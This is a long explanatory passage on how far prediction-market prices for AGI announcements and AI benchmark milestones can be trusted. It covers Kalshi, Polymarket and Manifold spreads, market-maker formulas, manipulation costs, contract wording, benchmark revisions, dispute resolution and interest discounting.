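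The contracts also differ. Kalshi relies on OpenAI itself to verify the announcement, whereas Polymarket also accepts a consensus of credible reporting. If Polymarket paid Yes and Kalshi did not, the trader would lose both halves of the pair, so an 8% chance of this would wipe out the expected profit. But this risk doesn't seem large enough to explain the whole gap. With Polymarket at 13%, an 8% chance would mean that Kalshi would not pay in more than half the cases where Polymarket did. The wording also differed in December, when the prices agreed.

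A contract change could have made the wording matter more. On 27 April, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments would no longer end when it reaches AGI, so, as Tech Trenches points out, a formal declaration no longer has that financial consequence. Kalshi's traders might have concluded that OpenAI would never bother to make one. But Polymarket was still at 14% three weeks later, so its traders must have missed the point or disagreed. The simpler explanation is that one exchange's quote was old or untradable, which could be checked by comparing both order books at the same moment.

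Prices also differ between questions on the same site. A commenter under Manifold's Turing test question pointed to an "arbitrage opportunity" against another question on the year of AGI. The commenter added that the AGI question would probably resolve later because of how its author had defined it. If the definitions differ, both prices may be right.

### Automated market makers

Nobody can trade on an order book when it has no orders. An automated market maker is a program that always offers to buy and sell, at a price that depends on what people have bought so far. Someone has to fund it, and that money subsidizes the traders who correct its prices.

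The best-known design is the logarithmic market scoring rule, invented by the economist Robin Hanson. Let y be the number of Yes contracts the program has sold and n the number of No contracts. The program keeps track of a total

C = b × ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)),

where ln is the natural logarithm and b is a number fixed at the start. A trader pays the amount by which the purchase raises C. The current price of Yes is

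p = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)),

so it starts at 50% when y and n are both zero and climbs as people buy Yes. A larger b makes it climb more slowly. It also increases the sponsor's worst possible loss, which is b × ln 2 for a market that opens at 50%.

By these formulas, moving the price up from p to r costs b × ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)). If the sponsor puts up a $1,000 subsidy, b is 1,000/0.693, or about 1,443. Moving the price from 10% to 20% costs 1,443 × ln(0.9/0.8), or $170, and the buyer receives 1,170 contracts at an average of 14.5¢. If the milestone is reached, the contracts pay $1,170, for a profit of $1,000. Otherwise the buyer loses the $170. The cost is proportional to the subsidy, so with a $100 subsidy the same move costs $17.

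The sponsor's possible loss also depends on the opening price. If a market opens at 10%, the sponsor can lose up to b × ln 10, because the program starts by selling Yes contracts cheaply. The same $1,000 then supports a b of only 434, and moving the price from 10% to 20% costs $51.

The name "scoring rule" comes from how the program rewards traders. Someone who moves the price from p to r gains b × ln(r/p) if the event happens and b × ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. Traders therefore make money by improving on the previous estimate and lose money by making it worse. If the true chance is 20%, a trader who moves the price there from 10% can expect to gain $64, which is a poor reward for studying AI progress and then waiting seven years.

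Manifold uses a related design. The program holds a pool of Yes and No shares and adjusts it after each trade so that the product of the two quantities stays constant. The question on AGI by 2030 seems to have about Ṁ100 in its pool (Ṁ is Manifold's sign for mana). If the pool holds 100 shares of each kind and the price is 50%, someone who spends Ṁ22 on Yes leaves 82 Yes shares and 122 No shares in the pool, which raises the price to 122/204, or 60%. The question has had about ten traders and Ṁ291 of trading, an average of Ṁ29 each, so a typical participant could have moved the forecast by more than 10 percentage points.

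A play-money market shows a single percentage whether ten people or 1,100 have bet, with no spread between bid and ask to indicate how uncertain that figure is. Kalshi's 9¢ spread at least makes the uncertainty visible.

### Manipulation, old orders and the people who trade

Moving a quote costs little when few people are watching. Suppose Ann and Ben agree to set their stakes in a $500 pot using the midpoint of Kalshi's "before 2029" contract. With a bid of 56¢ and an ask of 65¢, the midpoint is 60.5%, so Ann stakes $302.50 on the announcement. If Ben first posts a bid for one contract at 64¢, the midpoint rises to 64.5% and Ann stakes $322.50. This cuts Ben's stake by $20, and he can lose at most 64¢ on the exchange.

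In an automated market, a manipulator has to spend more but may get it all back. Pushing the price from 10% to 20% in a market with a $1,000 subsidy costs $170. If nobody else trades, the manipulator can sell the contracts back for the same $170, so raising the price for an afternoon can be almost free. A manipulator who holds the contracts until the market resolves should expect to lose $53 if the true chance is 10%.

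That $53 goes to whoever pushes the price back. Hanson and another economist, Ryan Oprea, have argued that manipulators can make a market more accurate because their losses attract better-informed traders. The argument works if those traders notice the error and find it worth correcting. Many would in an election market with a billion dollars at stake. But a professional who found a 10¢ error in Kalshi's "before 2030" contract would make only $147, even by trading against every contract in the open interest of 1,474.

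According to UA.News' *На платформі прогнозних ринків Kalshi обсяги інституційних торгів зросли на 4 124%*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fortune report, 822 institutional accounts traded $26.3 billion on Kalshi in October 2026. But sports contracts and combined bets make up about 85% of the exchange's volume, and finance and economics together make up less than 1%. The economist Eric Zitzewitz described some of the institutions as traders who exploit small bettors' mistakes, such as paying too much for unlikely outcomes. Such traders have little reason to look for those mistakes in a contract with $855 at stake. So the people who set prices on AGI are probably those who care about AI, the same sort of people who make public bets on it.

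A few traders may also know more than everyone else, because the people who decide on an announcement can bet on it or tell a friend. Drew reported that companies were hurrying to stop employees from betting with confidential information. The Daily Upside noted that anonymous political campaign staff had told NPR they made thousands of dollars betting on their own candidates.

Insiders move the price towards the truth, but market makers who fear trading against them widen the spread. Suppose a market maker, a person or firm that offers to buy and sell, puts the chance of Yes at 60%. One customer in ten knows the outcome, and the others buy or sell at random. Buy orders will then make up 55% of all orders if the answer is Yes and 45% if it is No. A buy order raises the chance of Yes to 0.33/0.51, or 65%, and a sell order lowers it to 0.27/0.49, or 55%, so the market maker has to ask 65¢ and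 bid 55¢ just to break even. This is almost exactly the spread on Kalshi's "before 2029" contract in April 2026. Nobody knew then what a company would announce in 2028, so real insiders can't fully explain that spread, but a small risk of trading against better-informed people is enough to produce a gap of this size.

The longer an order stays in the book, the more likely it is that someone will see news before the trader who placed it and trade against it. If Ann offers to sell Yes at 65¢ and goes on holiday, and a company then makes a qualifying announcement, someone will buy from her at 65¢ and collect a dollar. Careful traders therefore cancel their orders or set prices far from their real estimates, so the orders that remain in a quiet market tend to be cautiously priced or forgotten.

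All this suggests that prices on AI milestones are unreliable, but low trading is weak evidence by itself. If everyone thought 14% was the right probability for an OpenAI announcement, nobody would have a reason to trade, and a volume of $10 a day would be expected. One well-informed person who is willing to bet can also keep a price accurate without many trades, since anyone who tried to move it would lose money to that person.

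The spread between buy and sell offers helps distinguish agreement among traders from neglect. When traders agree, someone should be willing to buy just below the agreed price and sell just above it. Polymarket's OpenAI contract fit this pattern in May, with trades at 11¢ and 12¢ and, by Orrery's count, $9,100 of liquidity. Its price deserves more trust than that of a Kalshi contract with a 9¢ spread, although hardly anyone was trading either. But even a narrow spread shows only that someone is confident enough to risk some money, which would be just a few dollars if the offers at 11¢ and 12¢ were for 15 contracts each.

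### Checking a quote before using it

It is better to record a market's bid and ask, with the date, than a single percentage. If a page gives only the prices for buying Yes and buying No, the bid for Yes is 100¢ minus the price of No. On 4 November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* showed a 66% chance of a value between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion. Yes cost 68.3¢ and No cost 37.3¢, so the range from bid to ask was 62.7% to 68.3%. The page also showed a 7% chance of a value between $2 trillion and $2.25 trillion, with a range of 3.2% to 11.1%. In odds, that range is 30 to 1 against to 8 to 1 against, in a market with more than $300,000 of trading.

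If the contract belongs to a ladder, the next step is to compare it with the other deadlines. Prices should rise with each later deadline, and the chance of the event in each year should not change sharply without a reason. Where the ranges overlap, the ordering may narrow them, as it did in April when it cut 56–65% to 56–62%. For a $1,000 pot, the person betting on the announcement would then stake between $560 and $620. The two sides can negotiate within that range or settle on the midpoint, $590.

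Barnett and Sanders put $5,000 into their bet on economic growth, more than three times the open interest in Kalshi's "before 2030" contract in April and almost six times that in "before 2029". Nobody could have placed a bet that large on either contract without moving the price a long way. For a large bet, the useful figure is the average price across the whole stake, found by adding up the offers in the order book, level by level, until they cover it. If the offers run out first, the market has no price for a bet of that size. If the two sides plan to take their odds from a thin market, they should agree to average the bid and ask over several weeks, so that neither can gain $20 with an order for one contract.

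## Does the contract pay on the milestone the bet is about?

Usually it doesn't. The leading AGI contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket pay when a company announces AGI, so their prices depend on what executives say as well as on what AI systems can do. The private bets so far have been about exam grades, medals and economic growth, which no company can bring about with an announcement. Odds copied from an announcement contract into a bet on capability are therefore the odds of a different event.

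### What counts as an announcement

Kalshi's rule for OpenAI, as Solflare reproduces it, is a single sentence that doesn't define AGI or specify who can speak for the company.

The any-company version is stricter. According to Solflare, the announcement must be official and must state explicitly that the company has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. "AGI-like", "AGI-level" and "near-AGI" don't count. At least two business news outlets on Kalshi's list must have covered the company, presumably to stop traders from registering a company just to announce AGI.

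Manifold's *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?* had a looser rule. A claim by a top executive, such as chief executive Sam Altman or president Greg Brockman, was enough.

These differences became important in September 2026, when Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" at the launch of GPT-6 Astra. He predicted that people would date the creation of AGI to about this time, adding "I think it might be about this model", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. But he described this as his personal view, and Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* noted that the launch materials contained no formal claim of AGI. Days earlier, Altman had told a podcast that AGI was "a very poorly defined term", according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with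 Astra model release*.

Brockman's remarks would probably have satisfied the Manifold question if he had made them a year earlier. They probably fail Kalshi's any-company rule, because welcoming people to an era is not an explicit statement that OpenAI has achieved AGI. It is less clear whether they satisfy the one-sentence OpenAI rule.

Polymarket also accepts a consensus of credible reporting, so headlines could matter there. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) attributes the phrase to the company, but in the article's summary executives say only that this "could" be the moment. Traders holding Yes and traders holding No would therefore both quote this article to support their side.

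News coverage doesn't seem to mention any payout or formal dispute over these remarks. Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Saya AGI Has Arrived* (2026), published four days after the launch, was about what bettors thought OpenAI would announce before 2027, so the contract was presumably still open.

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had made a similar claim in March. *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise* (Jacobs, 2026) reported that the podcaster Lex Fridman had defined AGI as a system able to start and run a company worth over $1 billion. Huang said "I think we've achieved AGI", then put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. Six days after the interview came out, Kalshi's any-company contract for "before 2029" stood at 56%, so its traders didn't think the remark counted. Huang's September claim was about OpenAI's model, so he wasn't claiming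 that Nvidia had achieved AGI.

### Metaculus's tests

Metaculus's two best-known AGI questions are mostly about capability. "Weakly general AI" requires a single system that can do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize, a chatbot award
- score at least 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to
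- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US university entrance exam, from images of the pages
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (February 2026) reported that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted every test except the Atari game as passed. He credited the passes to three different models (GPT-4.5, GPT-3 and GPT-4), but the question requires one system to pass them all. A trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet No because of the Atari game and the single-system rule.

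Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* uses harder criteria, copied from Metaculus. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, and assemble a 1:8 scale model Ferrari from instructions. It must also average 90% on a broad set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

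The question can resolve through a direct demonstration, a credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts he picks. A company's statement can settle this question too, but it has to be about these tests, and Brockman did not mention the one that involves a model Ferrari.

The same events can resolve the four questions differently:

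| What happens before the deadline | Kalshi: OpenAI | Kalshi: any company | "Weakly general AI" | "First general AI system" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI officially says it has achieved AGI, but no system can finish the Atari game or build the car | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Google says so instead, with the same limitations | No | Yes | No | No |
| One system passes the four weaker tests but can't build the car, and nobody calls it AGI | No | No | Yes | No |
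| One system passes every test, and its maker calls it a useful assistant | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The dates can differ as well. "First general AI system" resolves to the day the winning system and its capabilities were first publicly described, even if the judgement comes later. If a lab unveiled such a system in November 2029 but waited until 2031 to call it AGI, Metaculus would record 2029, while every contract on Kalshi's ladders would have expired before the lab used the term.

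Even a system that passes every test may not be what a bettor means by AGI. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that calling the winning system AGI would be absurd. Only seven traders had taken part, so this is weak evidence, but the worry is reasonable because nothing in the four tests requires a system to run a company or develop a medicine, which are two of the author's examples of general ability.

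### Three probabilities in one price

The chance of an announcement depends on the chance c that the capability arrives by the deadline, the chance a that a company announces it if it does, and the chance f that a company announces AGI anyway if it doesn't. Ignoring the wait and the spread, the price should be

price = c × a + (1 − c) × f.

Suppose Ann thinks that AI has a 30% chance of matching people across most intellectual work before 2030. She puts the chance that a company announces AGI at 80% if it does and 40% if it doesn't. The contract is worth 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 24¢ + 28¢ = 52¢ to her. More than half of that comes from the case where a company announces AGI without having it. If Ann used 52% as the odds for a bet on the capability itself, she would stake $52 for what she thinks is a 30% chance of winning a $100 pot.

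Solving for the chance of the capability gives c = (price − f)/(a − f). Kalshi's any-company contract for "before 2030" stood at 71% in June. With Ann's 80% and 40%, that price implies a 78% chance of the capability. Raising the chance of an empty announcement from 40% to 60% lowers the result to 55%, and raising it to 70% lowers the result to 10%. Nobody can estimate the chance of an empty announcement to within ten points, so this price gives very little information about capability.

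The evidence is mixed on whether companies will formally declare AGI. OpenAI has had less reason to do so since it renegotiated its contract with Microsoft. Brockman said at the launch that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore" and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Tech Trenches. Altman also dislikes the word, which makes a formal announcement less likely even if the capability arrives.

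But "AGI" is defined loosely enough that a company could announce it at almost any time. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The 2023 Microsoft contract reportedly used a different test, $100 billion in profit. Brockman relied on neither when he said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI did not publish Astra's score on GDPval, its own test of economically valuable tasks. A contract that pays when any company announces AGI is even more exposed to empty announcements, since a single eager firm with enough press coverage could trigger it.

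### When the benchmark changes

Betting on a benchmark score avoids the problem of what companies choose to say, but the benchmark may change before the bet ends.

Suppose two people bet in July 2025 on whether an AI would score 90% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest tier of a benchmark of advanced mathematics problems. The tier then had 50 problems. The research group Epoch AI later fixed errors affecting 42% of the whole benchmark, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) has 43 problems. If the original answer key was wrong for the seven missing problems, a perfect mathematician could have scored at most 86% on the old set, and the person betting on AI could not have won. On the corrected set, OpenAI reports 98% for GPT-6 Astra, or 42 out of 43. The winner therefore depends on which version the contract means, and "FrontierMath Tier 4" alone could mean either.

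SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, had a similar problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that OpenAI audited 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that wrote only correct code might have stuck at around 84%. Models had also seen some of the problems in training, so a higher score could partly reflect memory. A bet on a 90% score would have depended on something neither side had in mind. If developers then stopped publishing scores, the sceptic might win by default.

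A benchmark can also produce two different scores for the same model, even if neither is later corrected. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI system into unfamiliar games without instructions and measures how well it works out what to do. Business Standard reported that, on launch day, Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on another that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. If a bet set a threshold between those scores, such as 85%, and didn't specify the setup, both sides could claim to have won.

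The sceptic could reasonably argue that the standard setup exists to compare companies fairly. The person betting on AI could reply that people remember their own reasoning between moves, so denying an AI that memory makes the test artificially hard. Live Science also reported that rival developers couldn't use the more generous setup, which matters for comparing companies but not for whether any AI can do the task.

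Even an unchanged test can become hard to apply. Metaculus's administrators have had to study transcripts of old Loebner contests to work out what winning the silver prize would involve.

### Who decides

When the wording of a Kalshi contract doesn't settle whether it pays, a member of staff decides, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. This is quick, but traders have to trust one company's judgement.

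Polymarket settles disputes over outcomes by a vote. According to ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, approved proposers suggest an outcome for the AGI contract, and disputes go to a system called UMA. People who own UMA's cryptocurrency stake it on the answer they vote for, and the losers forfeit some of it to the winners, so each voter earns money by agreeing with the majority. The correct answer is usually the easiest to agree on, and voters also want people to keep trusting the system because that supports the currency's value. But someone who thinks Brockman's remarks count, and expects most other voters to disagree, does better by voting No.

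Astral Codex Ten describes how traders bet over $100 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. It was unclear whether the jackets he wore qualified, and voters changed sides several times before settling on No. In a market on a US–Ukraine minerals deal, a group of Yes holders waited until Polymarket's staff were away and few people were voting, then pushed for a ruling that an earlier, failed agreement had counted. According to the blog, this was the only genuine breakdown of the system. An AGI contract with $78,000 traded by early June offers such a group little money, though it may also attract few voters who have read the rules carefully.

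On Manifold, the person who wrote a question normally decides how it resolves. The writer of the question on Metaculus's test promised to go by whether he felt comfortable calling the system AGI, and to ask a couple of researchers he likes if he was unsure. The "weak AGI" question relied on agreement among "industry experts", and one potential bettor refused to take part because he thought such experts were biased. In a private bet, the two sides can choose anyone as judge, including one of themselves, as when Caplan graded the exams in his bet with Barnett.

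### Writing a bet that can be settled

Settling a contract on a named data series leaves the least room for argument. Kalshi's contract on which company will have the best AI at the end of 2026 uses the LM Arena leaderboard, where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Traders had exchanged over $8.7 million on it by 14 August, according to Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026). Using the leaderboard narrows the milestone, because "best AI" then means the one whose answers voters prefer. A long bet also has to specify which leaderboard and settings to use, and what happens if the operator changes its method.

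Fallback sources help only if they come in a fixed order. Kalshi's any-company rule lists about twenty sources, including company statements, regulatory filings and news organisations, without ranking them. ClearMarket classifies Polymarket's AGI contract as "multiple sources, no tie-break". Ann and Ben could instead agree to use the test's operator first, then a named research group, then an arbiter.

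The rule for close calls can change the value of a bet. Metaculus can annul a question, and a Manifold author can resolve one to a percentage. In Ann and Ben's bet, Ann staked $100 and Ben $400. Cancelling returns both stakes, but splitting the pot equally gives Ann $250. If a close call has a 10% chance, an equal split is worth $15 more to Ann on average than a refund, or 15% of her stake. A refund is fairer unless their odds already account for the split.

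The arbiter should be someone with no stake in the bet, and a long bet needs a named replacement in case that person dies or loses interest. Metaculus's three-person panel is not fully independent, because the question's author sits on it and chooses the other two members. Ann and Ben could instead each choose one member and have those two choose the third.

For a bet on ARC-AGI-3, the bettors might write that Ann wins if the test's operator publishes a score of at least 85% on its standard setup by the deadline. If the operator corrects the test, the corrected version applies from then on, but any win before the correction stands. If the operator withdraws the test, the arbiter may run the last published version, with the bettors sharing the cost. If that is impossible, both bettors get their stakes back.

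## Why is the price of a contract that pays in several years not simply a probability?

Even when a contract's terms exactly match a bet, its price can differ from the probability because the buyer pays today and collects years later. Few people trading Polymarket's contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025 can have doubted the answer, yet No traded at around 96¢ for months, according to *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, a 2026 paper by Jonas Gebele and Florian Matthes. Someone who paid 96¢ and collected a dollar after a year gained 4.2%, roughly a year's interest on savings, so traders could have accepted that price without believing the Second Coming had a 4% chance.

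Other reports give slightly different prices. BitPinas' *Will Jesus Christ Return in 2025?* (2025) reports that Yes peaked at about 3.3% in May and fell to 2% by mid-July. If the peak came in mid-May, someone who bought No then paid 96.7¢ and earned 5.5% a year, while someone who bought it in mid-July earned about 4.5%. All these returns are close to what a cautious investor could earn elsewhere. Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ's Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026) put the total bet on the question at $3.3 million.

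### Measuring the discount

Gebele and Matthes write the price of a contract as

price = probability × discount factor.

The discount factor is the value today of a dollar paid at settlement. At 4% a year, it is 0.96 for a one-year wait and 0.87 for three and a half years. Besides lost interest, it can include the compensation traders want for the risk that the exchange fails or misjudges the result, and for the trouble of selling early if they need the money.

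A contract that pays $1 could trade at 96¢ because the payout is certain but discounted by 4% for the wait, or because it has a 96% chance of paying and no discount. Gebele and Matthes therefore looked for contracts with so little doubt left that the discount should explain most of the gap between the price and $1. Of the 323,342 markets Polymarket had listed by the end of 2025, they kept the 36,349 that ran for at least two weeks, had some trading, and had one side at 90¢ or more for seven days in a row. They then dropped markets whose prices later reversed sharply. For the main estimate, they also excluded groups of linked contracts that let traders get cash back early, which made up three-quarters of the 36,349.

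They then sorted the prices by time to settlement and took the highest ones at each distance, reasoning that these reflect the least doubt about the outcome. For example, a price of 98¢ for a contract that pays $1 in half a year implies a return of 4.1% a year. The estimated return depends on how high they set the cutoff for the prices they included.

| Price used at each distance | Average yearly rate | Fall in the horizon effect |
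|---|---|---|
| The highest | 3.06% | 48% |
| The price that 0.1% of observations exceed | 4.36% | 60% |
| The price that 0.5% of observations exceed | 6.89% | 88% |

Near-certain contracts tend to look more underpriced the further they are from settlement, a pattern called the horizon effect. In 154,298 daily prices from 4,273 markets, the gap between price and outcome grew by 1.7 percentage points for every extra 100 days to settlement. When Gebele and Matthes divided each price by the discount factor, the growth fell to 0.9, 0.7 or 0.2 points, depending on the discount rate, and the smallest of these is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

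Estimating a discount from near-certain prices and then using it to correct near-certain prices risks circularity. To guard against this, Gebele and Matthes split the events into five groups and corrected each group with rates from the other four. The effect still fell by 56–93%. But this check can't separate the effect of waiting from the effect of doubt. Gebele and Matthes acknowledge that if traders have more doubts about distant events, those doubts will raise the estimated rate in every group. The 6.89% figure probably includes some of this doubt, which would help explain why the correction removes so much of the effect.

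Dropping the markets that reversed also makes the remaining contracts look too cheap. A contract that trades at 95¢ and then loses has to reverse sharply, so this rule removes many of the cases in which the doubt was justified. The effect is especially strong over long terms, when there is more time for a surprise. The two lower rates are easier to believe, partly because they are close to ordinary interest rates.

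The correction also helps much less with prices in general. Among prices more than 180 days from settlement, it reduced the mean squared gap between prices and actual frequencies by 20%, but the overall forecast error by only 0.6%. These rates also come from contracts much shorter than the longest AI bets. Before the 2024 election, the typical contract had about 144 days to run. Applying 4.36% a year to a seven-year contract assumes that people charge the same rate for a much longer wait.

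Traders are paid when a contract settles, which may be well after the event. On the eve of the 2024 US election, Polymarket warned that it might not pay winners until the inauguration (Lake 2024, *Polymarket users who bet on the presidential election might not see payouts*). At 4.36% a year, that eleven-week wait would cost the holder of a winning contract about 0.9¢ per dollar in lost interest. Payment on an AGI contract could be similarly delayed if traders disputed what counted as an announcement.

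### Yes and No can't both have the discount

Suppose everyone gives a milestone a 20% chance, and the contract settles in three and a half years. With a discount factor of 0.872, the equation gives 17.4¢ for Yes and 69.7¢ for No. A trader could then buy one of each for 87.2¢, immediately exchange the pair for a dollar, and make 12.8¢. Traders would keep doing this until the two prices added up to a dollar, which is also what a new pair costs.

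The equation can therefore hold for at most one side. In the Jesus contract it holds for No, which trades at the price of a near-certain dollar less a year's interest. The other 4¢ is the price of Yes, although the same equation would value Yes at almost nothing. Dividing by the discount factor is therefore a sensible correction for a likely outcome but moves the estimate the wrong way for an unlikely one. It would raise the chance of the Second Coming implied by the price from 4% to 4.2%.

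Someone still has to pay 4¢ for Yes. According to Protos' *Why Polymarket users are betting that Jesus Christ will return*, Eric Neyman, an AI alignment researcher, wondered who would, and ruled out religious zealots, jokers and people betting on a mistaken ruling. His friend Jesse Richardson, a Polymarket trader, suggested that the buyers were betting that No holders would later need money for other bets. Those holders would then sell No cheaply, and the price of Yes would rise.

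*Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?*, a post by Neyman, describes a case where this happened. In late October 2024, traders could buy Yes on Kamala Harris winning Kentucky for 0.3¢, though Neyman put her chance at 0.1%. On election day the price reached about 1.5¢ because No holders badly wanted cash to bet on closer races. Anyone who had bought Yes at 0.3¢ could then sell for about five times what they paid, even though Harris was never likely to win the state.

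A commenter under Neyman's post objected that a No holder could borrow from a bank against a payout that was almost guaranteed. If borrowing were cheap and quick enough, the market would be too small to affect the cost of money, and the bump in the price would disappear. The objection is right in principle, but the Kentucky price suggests that traders could not borrow so easily at the time.

### The range in which nobody trades

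For an AI milestone, the chance is often nowhere near 0% or 100%, so neither side is a safe dollar with a discount. Suppose every trader believes the chance is q and wants a return of R over the whole term. A Yes contract at price p pays q on average, so it is worth buying only if q is at least p(1 + R). Nobody buys Yes above

q/(1 + R).

A No contract costs 1 − p and pays 1 − q on average, so it is worth buying only if 1 − q is at least (1 − p)(1 + R). Rearranged, this means that nobody buys No while Yes is below

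(q + R)/(1 + R).

If the event has a 20% chance of happening and savings earn 4% a year for three and a half years, R is 14.7% and the two limits are 17.4¢ and 30.3¢. At any price between them, a savings account has a higher expected return than either side of the contract. An old quote of 28¢ could therefore remain for months, even if every trader thinks it should be 20¢, because traders would lose more in interest than they would expect to gain by correcting it.

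The range is 12.8¢ wide whatever the chance, but its position changes.

| Chance everyone believes in | Nobody buys Yes above | Nobody buys No while Yes is below | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.4¢ | 17.2¢ | 10.8¢ |
| 20% | 17.4¢ | 30.3¢ | 23.8¢ |
| 50% | 43.6¢ | 56.4¢ | 50.0¢ |
| 80% | 69.7¢ | 82.6¢ | 76.2¢ |
| 95% | 82.8¢ | 95.6¢ | 89.2¢ |

A certain dollar in three and a half years is worth only 87.2¢ today, so even someone who thinks the milestone impossible shouldn't buy No while Yes is below 12.8¢. For any estimate of the probability, this discount leaves a range of Yes prices at which neither side is worth buying. If the chance is 95%, almost all of that range is below 95¢, so a price picked from it at random would probably be too low, while for a 5% chance most of the range is too high.

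The same calculation can also turn a price into a range of probabilities. If Yes is quoted at 30¢ and nobody wants to trade, the traders' shared estimate of the chance could be anywhere from 20% to 34%. The range depends heavily on the return they want. If they all put the chance at 20%, nobody wants to trade at prices from 18¢ to 28¢ at the lowest of Gebele and Matthes's three rates, or from 16¢ to 37¢ at the highest.

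Unlike the Jesus contract, a milestone contract may pay Yes buyers long before the deadline. If the milestone is equally likely to be reached at any time in the three and a half years, a winning Yes buyer waits half that time on average. This raises the most a Yes buyer would pay from 17.4¢ to 18.7¢. A winning No buyer still has to wait for the deadline.

Real traders disagree, so some trading takes place. The money-at-risk asymmetry, as Antweiler calls it in *Long-Term Prediction Markets*, then affects the price. At a price of 20¢, a Yes buyer gives up 2.9¢ of interest over the term, while a No buyer, who puts in 80¢, gives up 11.8¢. Buying Yes therefore makes sense for anyone who puts the chance above 22.9%, but buying No only for someone who puts it below 8.2%.

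Suppose traders' beliefs are spread evenly between 0% and 40%, and everyone who finds a side attractive buys the same number of contracts. Without a wait for payment, the price would settle at the average belief, 20¢. With the wait, Yes and No orders balance at 23.8¢, and 37% of the traders don't trade. The wait keeps people out of the market and pushes the price towards 50¢. Antweiler reached the same two conclusions with a more elaborate model, in which cautious traders buy more when they disagree more with the price.

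### Paying people to wait

Exchanges can reduce the distortion by paying interest on open positions. Kalshi began doing this in October 2024, at 4.05% a year, for positions in all its markets, including those on AGI. The variable rate had fallen to 3.25% by February 2026, and Kalshi's help page now lists 3.5%. Customers must be in the United States and keep an average of at least $250 in cash and positions, so a $100 stake alone earns nothing.

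At 3.5%, interest makes up 12.8 of the 14.7 percentage points that the traders in the example want over three and a half years. They need only the remaining 1.9 points from the contract's price, so the price range for a 20% chance narrows to between 19.6¢ and 21.5¢. (This assumes that the price stays level on average, because Kalshi pays interest on a position's current value, not the price paid.) But some traders compare a contract with the stock market, and if they want 10% a year, the range is still 15.8¢ to 36.9¢. In a thin market, the interest can also be too high or too low, because Kalshi values positions at the last traded price.

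Polymarket pays a "holding reward" of 4% a year only on selected events. In March 2026 there were thirteen, none of them about AI. They included the 2028 presidential election, a ceasefire in Ukraine and whether Xi Jinping would leave office before 2027. The rate was still 4% in May, according to the Polymarket Guide. The company pays the rewards out of its own treasury and can change or cap them at any time.

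These selective rewards could make the prices of other contracts less accurate. Someone who holds 100 Yes and 100 No contracts on a qualifying event has a position worth about $100 whatever happens, and earns $4 a year on it. Gebele and Matthes suggest that traders with this option may demand a higher return from contracts that don't qualify, though the data don't yet show this clearly. If they are right, this would affect Polymarket's AGI contract, which doesn't qualify.

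Antweiler proposed a more general remedy, in which the exchange invests traders' cash in a diversified portfolio. Barnett and Sanders similarly tied their stakes to an index fund. If the fund doubles, Barnett risks $2,000 to win $8,000 instead of $1,000 to win $4,000. The break-even chance is still 20%, however long the bet runs, provided the fund does equally well whoever wins.

A private bet with no deposit has no cost of waiting. If Ann and Ben each keep their money in the bank until 2034, odds of 4 to 1 still break even at a probability of 20%. They would be wrong to base their odds on a 28¢ price from an exchange that pays no interest, because part of that price may compensate No buyers for tying up their money, and Ben isn't tying up any.

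Exchanges can also return some of the money early. Suppose exactly one of three companies, A, B or C, will have the best AI at the end of the year, and a trader buys No on A and No on B. At least one of the two contracts will pay a dollar, and both will if C comes first, so together they are equivalent to a dollar in cash and one Yes on C. In some groups of linked contracts, Polymarket lets traders swap the two No contracts for the dollar and the Yes, so they get the dollar immediately and wait only for any payout on C.

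The discount on each contract shrinks as the number of outcomes grows. If a year's wait costs 4¢ on the dollar and an event has five possible outcomes, the No contracts on four outcomes that everyone has ruled out should trade at about 99¢ each, instead of 96¢. Gebele and Matthes found this pattern on Polymarket, where No prices were closest to a dollar for events with the most outcomes. A single yes-or-no question, such as whether OpenAI will announce AGI before 2027, keeps the full discount because it has no set of No contracts to convert.

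Kalshi has a comparable feature that returns cash early on hedged positions, in groups where only one outcome can happen and in what it calls "directional" groups. Traders have to switch it on, and Kalshi's *Collateral Return* warns that they may then be unable to sell those positions. If the AGI ladder counts as a directional group, the feature would change the value of the trade on its misordered prices in April. Yes on "before 2030" and No on "before 2029" cost $1.06 together and were sure to pay at least $1. If Kalshi returned that dollar at once, a trader would have only 6¢ at stake, and an expected gain of 4¢ would be well worth the wait.

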